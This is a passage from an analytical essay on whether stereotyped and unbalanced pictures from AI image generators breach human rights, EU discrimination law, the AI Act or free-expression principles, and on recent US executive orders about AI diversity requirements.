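Under this distinction, the provider's responsibility can differ for similar pictures. Suppose a charity types "a poor family", gets a degrading picture of African people and publishes it. The provider arguably contributed, because its generator added the stereotype by default. If the charity had asked for exactly that picture, the stereotype would have come from the charity, and the provider's role would be closer to that of a link. If an employer uses only generated pictures of men on its careers page and then hires only men, the provider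 contributed to the page, but any contribution by the provider to the hiring would need separate proof.

Under the principles, companies should also deal with the most severe risks first. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. The harm from unbalanced content is relatively minor in gravity but affects a very large number of people. It is unclear how hard the harm is to undo, because a provider can change a default within days but can't withdraw pictures that people have already published.

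B-Tech, a project of the UN human rights office, applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies and has published a taxonomy of the human rights risks of generative AI. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, a rights-based approach directs attention to "specific harms to people's dignity and equality" and supplies agreed norms for assessing them. These norms are useful because companies otherwise define "bias" for themselves. But listing discrimination as a risk in a taxonomy doesn't establish that a particular set of pictures violates anyone's rights. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* also addresses which company should act, by tracing how suppliers, developers and users are each connected to a possible harm.

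In a June 2024 report, Ashwini K.P., the UN Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism, asked states to consider prohibiting AI systems with "unacceptable human rights risks", including those that violate the ban on racial discrimination. She also asked companies to assess human rights risks at every stage of design, development and deployment. According to Amnesty, she linked biased results to the over- and under-representation of ethnic groups in training data, and to the use of incomplete or synthetic data. An earlier Special Rapporteur, E. Tendayi Achiume, argued in 2020 that states may need to ban some digital technologies outright until they can reduce human rights risks.

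### Amnesty's call for a prohibition

Amnesty goes further still and wants states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping, as well as those that have "demonstrated patterns of discrimination". It uses the term standalone for products sold mainly for their ability to generate content, including ChatGPT, DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

Amnesty's legal case is much more developed on privacy than on equality. It applies an established three-part test to privacy (a clear law, a legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality) and concludes that the systems fundamentally conflict with that right. On equality, it finds "significant risks". Its evidence about pictures is a handful of published studies, such as one in which 69.7% of the Australian pharmacists drawn by DALL-E were men, although 64% of the country's pharmacists are women. This is good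 evidence of a skew, but Amnesty doesn't explain what makes a skew a violation.

The proposed ban also lacks a threshold. Nearly every generator in the audits has shown a pattern that someone could call discriminatory, so the ban might cover almost all of them. Ending unlawful scraping would not necessarily solve the problem either. A company could license every picture from a stock library, with the consent of everyone pictured, and still produce a generator that draws leaders only as men.

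Amnesty's demands of companies are more practical. It asks them to find and eliminate discriminatory biases, consult the groups affected, publish the risks they identify, and withdraw a model if they can't correct it. Amnesty sent its findings to ten companies. In its reply, OpenAI cited its usage policies and its limits on personal information in training, while Meta mostly linked to existing reports. According to Amnesty's summary, neither reply addressed stereotyped images. Google, Midjourney and Stability AI had not replied by publication.

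### "A CEO" under EU discrimination law

EU law has more specific rules than the treaties, and some of them bind companies. Hacker and colleagues apply these rules to a generator that produces almost only images of white men when repeatedly prompted for "CEO". They assume that the output fails every plausible baseline, so they can consider the legal question separately from the statistical one.

| Claim | What it requires | Difficulty with the CEO pictures |
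|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination | Less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic | The generator makes no decision about any real woman |
| Indirect discrimination | A particular disadvantage from a neutral practice | The disadvantage is hard to identify |
| Harassment | Violated dignity and a hostile or degrading environment | A picture of a man in a suit degrades nobody |

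A claim must first fall within the law's scope. EU directives cover employment for all the main protected characteristics. For goods and services, they cover only sex and ethnic origin, although some countries go further. A disabled person who objects to a generator depicting disabled people in wheelchairs therefore has no claim under these directives unless the images relate to employment.

Sex discrimination claims face another obstacle. The 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services excludes "the content of media and advertising". Whether a generated picture counts as media content is debatable, but a provider would surely argue that it does. The directive on racial equality has no such exclusion.

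The most helpful precedents for direct discrimination concern public statements. A director of the Belgian company Feryn said publicly that it would not recruit "immigrants", and in 2008 the EU's Court of Justice treated the statement as direct discrimination. The court later ruled similarly on a lawyer who said on the radio that their firm would not hire gay people. Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions from these cases. The statement must be public, have a real connection to an employer's recruitment policy, and appear, at least to the group concerned, to have a decisive influence on hiring.

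A user who asks a chat assistant for a picture of a CEO and gets a man has no reason to see the picture as anyone's hiring policy. Applicants could more plausibly see pictures on an employer's careers page that way, since the page is public and connected to recruitment. But a row of male leaders is not an explicit statement that women will not be hired, so a court would have to accept that applicants reasonably read it as one.

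At first, indirect discrimination seems to fit the facts better. Hacker and colleagues suggest treating the whole generator as the neutral practice. They compare it to a nightclub's decision to employ bouncers, which is neutral even if some of the bouncers turn away people from minorities. This approach would let a court examine the generator's overall effect. But the people turned away lose access to the nightclub, whereas women can still use the generator on the same terms as men, even when its images of CEOs don't include women.

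A claimant might argue that the disadvantage lies in the service itself. Suppose a woman wants a picture of a female CEO for a presentation, and the default produces one 5% of the time. If she keeps repeating the generic prompt, she will need 20 attempts on average, while a man who wants a male CEO will usually need one. Adding the word "female" normally removes this measurable difference, and a court may consider one extra word too trivial to count as a disadvantage. The argument is stronger when rewording fails, as it largely did for the disabled users who tried to correct pictures of themselves. Even then, EU law on services would cover only sex and ethnic origin, not disability.

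Harassment is unwelcome conduct that is connected with a protected characteristic and has the aim or result of violating someone's dignity and creating a hostile or humiliating environment. A claimant must prove both of these elements, but doesn't have to show a decision or a material loss.

German judges have applied the second condition strictly. In 2009 the Federal Labour Court found that xenophobic graffiti an employer had left in a workplace toilet didn't create a hostile environment, because it affected only a small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues think a chatbot that makes racist remarks is different, because conversation is the service it provides. They also propose that courts presume a chatbot repeats such remarks to other users, unless the company proves the remark was a rare exception.

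Even on this generous reading, they conclude that unbalanced content generally falls short of harassment, which normally involves more direct and aggressive conduct. The sexualised pictures of Latin American women would make a stronger case for harassment. They concern both sex and ethnic origin, and the users had asked only for "a woman" from a particular country. An audit could also count how often such pictures appear, so that repetition would not have to be presumed.

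If a claimant overcame these problems, the provider would have to justify the default. Hacker and colleagues reject the defence that the pictures merely reflect the world, because discrimination law exists partly to stop people from repeating past inequality on the ground that it is customary. They would expect the provider at least to make reasonable efforts to diversify the training data or the output. Overall, they conclude that unbalanced content is "not always clearly prohibited".

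### Is there a practice to challenge?

In *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue that the law has trouble with generators for a different reason: discrimination law assumes a specific decision by an identifiable actor using identifiable criteria. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the classic American case, a court could isolate a company's diploma requirement and strike it down. A generator has no such requirement to remove, because its output comes from billions of numbers. The actor may also be hard to identify, since one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell the product.

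This is right about individual numbers but overstated about causes. The experiments on open generators showed that captions, the text encoder and guidance all affect the skew, and a company can change each of them. A rule that adds a woman to some prompts but not others is even easier to identify.

American employment law also addresses opaque processes. Since 1991, the statute that bans job discrimination has let courts treat an employer's whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. The harder problem is that a generator drawing a CEO isn't deciding about anyone's employment. That problem would disappear if an employer used the same underlying model to rank applicants, however opaque the model was.

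Abiri and Towfigh conclude that regulation has to cover how models are built, including their data and training methods, because later corrections change a model's output without changing what it has learned. They cite Google's Gemini as an example of a crude correction. Their argument also extends to minority cultures. A minority school can choose its own textbooks, but the community it serves can't afford to train its own foundation model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If the school illustrates its lessons with a general-purpose generator, it brings the majority's defaults into those lessons. Article 22 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union to respect cultural, religious and linguistic diversity, but the provision is so general that it would be hard to use to sue a company over a picture.

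### Decisions about other portrayals

Hacker and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that there was hardly any case law on discrimination by AI, let alone by generators. But courts and regulators have decided several related questions, and those decisions help predict how they might treat generated images.

In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a complaint from a woman whose bank addressed customers with masculine nouns. The court reasoned that by common usage a masculine noun such as "Kunde" (customer) can refer to a person of any sex. This reasoning doesn't carry over to pictures, because a photograph of a man can't include women the way a masculine noun can. It therefore wouldn't support a provider who argued by analogy that a man is just the generic CEO.

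Another German court ruled in 2021 that the railway company Deutsche Bahn had discriminated against a non-binary customer by offering only the titles "Mr" and "Ms" in its online shop. The customer could still buy a ticket, but the court counted having to deny one's own identity to complete the form as a disadvantage, even though it was intangible. Someone who asks an image generator for "a CEO" and gets a man, however, doesn't have to state anything false about themselves.

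In *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint by a man of Roma origin about a book and two dictionaries that repeated insulting ideas about Roma people. The court accepted that negative stereotyping of a group can, once it reaches a certain level, affect its members' sense of identity and self-worth, and so fall under their right to private life. The man lost because the court found that the Turkish courts had weighed the interests properly. The principle could support a complaint about demeaning generated pictures, but it would be a complaint against a state for failing to protect people, and unbalanced content may not reach the required level.

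Advertising regulators have set a lower threshold. Since 2019, British advertising rules have banned gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. That August, the Advertising Standards Authority ruled against a Volkswagen advertisement that showed men as astronauts and an athlete, and a woman sitting beside a pram. The regulator objected to the contrast between these scenes, none of which would be objectionable alone, so it was in effect judging unbalanced content. It could do so because one company had chosen all the scenes and shown them together, whereas a generator's pictures reach different people at different times.

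Broadcasting law can also apply to content as a whole. Abiri and Towfigh cite *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that democracy requires diversity in overall programme content. The case concerned opinions and access to television, and the duty to ensure diversity fell on the state. Still, it shows that European judges can assess a body of content without finding fault with any single item.

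### The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Council of Europe

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its detailed rules on biased data to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and a general image generator isn't one of these. Providers of general-purpose models have had documentation and copyright duties since August 2025. The Act also provides for marking generated content, but this doesn't change who appears in the images.

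Only companies that make the largest models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Hacker and colleagues thought that risk assessments for these models should include discrimination, and that a future code of practice would show whether they did. The code, published in July 2025, requires companies to always assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons and similar threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It mentions fundamental rights among the other things a company should consider, so the company has considerable freedom to decide whether stereotyped pictures matter enough.

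The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act against illegal content once they know about it, but this doesn't help if the pictures are legal. Its duties on very large platforms and search engines are more promising. These services must assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, including human dignity and non-discrimination, even if the content is legal and no victim has come forward. A platform with its own image generator could reasonably include unbalanced content in that assessment. A provider that sells only to developers would not be covered.

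Other EU laws offer less help. Data protection law applies only to identifiable people, so it doesn't cover the invented CEO. The revised Product Liability Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and its preamble states that discrimination alone shouldn't trigger liability. Hacker and colleagues saw more promise in a proposed AI Liability Directive, whose preamble mentioned violations of dignity and equality, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

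The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to respect human dignity and equality throughout the life of an AI system, and to take measures to overcome inequalities. Each party decides how to apply these duties to private companies, so the convention's effect on image generators will depend on national law.

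The Council's 2019 recommendation on sexism matches the problem more closely. Its definition of sexism includes a "visual representation" based on the idea that people are inferior because of their sex, and the effects it lists include reinforcing gender stereotypes. But the recommendation isn't binding, and a critic would still have to show that an all-male set of CEO images is based on an idea of inferiority, which was also the hardest step in the moral argument about demeaning images.

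### Proposals to change the law

Hacker and colleagues want EU discrimination law to recognise some intangible harms. They draw on *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court held that segregated schools were unequal even when their buildings, curricula and teachers were equally good, because separation gave Black children a feeling of inferiority. They take from the case only the idea that a service can be equally accessible to everyone and still treat people unequally, and they stress that they don't consider generated pictures comparable to segregation.

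The comparison with *Brown* supports changing the law more than it supports a claim under existing law. In *Brown*, a state rule separated children, and the court could point to the effect on them. A generator's default images do not separate anyone, and how much they affect people's self-respect is uncertain. A legislature can act on a plausible risk, but a court applying existing law generally needs proof of a disadvantage.

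Discrimination law mainly targets the company that uses an AI system, whether or not that company knew of the problem. Hacker and colleagues also propose making the developer liable, so that a victim could sue either company for the full amount, and the companies would then divide the cost between them. This makes sense for generators, because the user of a closed product can't retrain it and often can't turn off its prompt rewriting.

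They would also extend the AI Act's rules on training data to all general-purpose models and require those models' providers to test for biased output. The testing rule seems better because it would detect bias whatever the cause. Balanced training pictures can still come with skewed captions, and guidance can widen the gap again, so a provider could meet a rule about representative data and still sell a generator that draws mostly men.

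Hacker and colleagues suggest a "corridor" that would let the business deploying a generator choose how inclusive its output should be, above a legal minimum. For example, a museum could choose strict historical accuracy, and a careers service could choose wide variety. They consider a general duty to produce particular inclusive content largely unsuitable, because people disagree about what counts as inclusive and each language and legal system would need its own version. They add that it raises questions about free speech. They also accept that no law can guarantee every group equal representation in every context, and that the current requirement to show a disadvantage or a hostile environment usefully filters out minor complaints.

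### Free expression

Any rule about who appears in pictures restricts expression to some degree. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to impart and receive information and ideas, and allows limits only under strict conditions, such as when they are necessary to protect the rights of others. It usually protects even unpleasant stereotypes, unless they amount to hate speech.

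The severity of the restriction depends on what the rule controls. A ban on pictures of male CEOs would be absurd and surely unlawful, but a duty to vary the images produced by a prompt that doesn't mention sex would still let users ask for a man and let anyone publish the result. The provider has a stronger objection than users do, because the state would be telling it what its product should express. That objection is weaker if the provider says the skew is an unintended by-product of the data, because then the default expresses no view that the law could suppress.

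American law gives the provider more protection. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't use its discrimination law to make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the websites would be the designer's own expression. A provider could argue that a state can't make it generate images of female CEOs either. Courts haven't settled whether an AI system's output counts as the company's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech, though the case was still at an early stage.

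### Victims and proof

The lack of an identifiable victim doesn't necessarily prevent a discrimination claim in Europe. In the Feryn case, a Belgian equality body brought the claim although no rejected applicant had come forward, and the Court of Justice held that direct discrimination doesn't depend on finding a person who has suffered it. National law can therefore allow a public body or an association to sue over a pattern, but the claimant would still have to show that the pattern is discriminatory.

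Causation is a greater difficulty, at least for individual claims. Suppose that employers reject a share $r_0$ of applicants without having seen skewed pictures and a larger share $r_1$ after seeing them. If the pictures never help an applicant, the chance that a particular rejection in the second group was due to the pictures is

$$P = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

In the hiring experiment with unusually attractive generated faces, participants would have turned down 22.6% of the real applicants in one group and 27.5% in the other. That gives $P = 4.9/27.5$, or about 18%. Even if the effect were just as large among real employers, a court that asks whether the pictures more likely than not caused a rejection would have to dismiss every applicant's claim. Yet the pictures would have caused nearly one in five rejections. Rules that make providers test and correct their products suit this kind of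 harm much better than individual lawsuits, although they also require some evidence that the harm is real.

### US policy against diversity requirements

European proposals would make providers add variety, but the US government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that seem neutral but have unequal effects. The order didn't repeal the statute that bans such practices in employment, so workers can still sue.

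A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025. It criticises an AI model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" includes historical accuracy, and "ideological neutrality" means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December 2025.

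The order governs only what the government buys. It covers models that produce language, so it could apply to a chat assistant that makes pictures but perhaps not to a separate image generator. Even so, a provider that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid hidden diversity instructions in all its products, since maintaining two versions costs money.

The order may be compatible with a European duty to vary defaults. Its objection is to false pictures of history, which nobody in the European debate defends, and it exempts judgements that the user asks for or can readily see. Random variety in images of "a CEO" isn't historically false, because the prompt doesn't refer to any real person. A provider that let users see and edit its rewritten prompts could reasonably argue that it complied with both the order and the duty.
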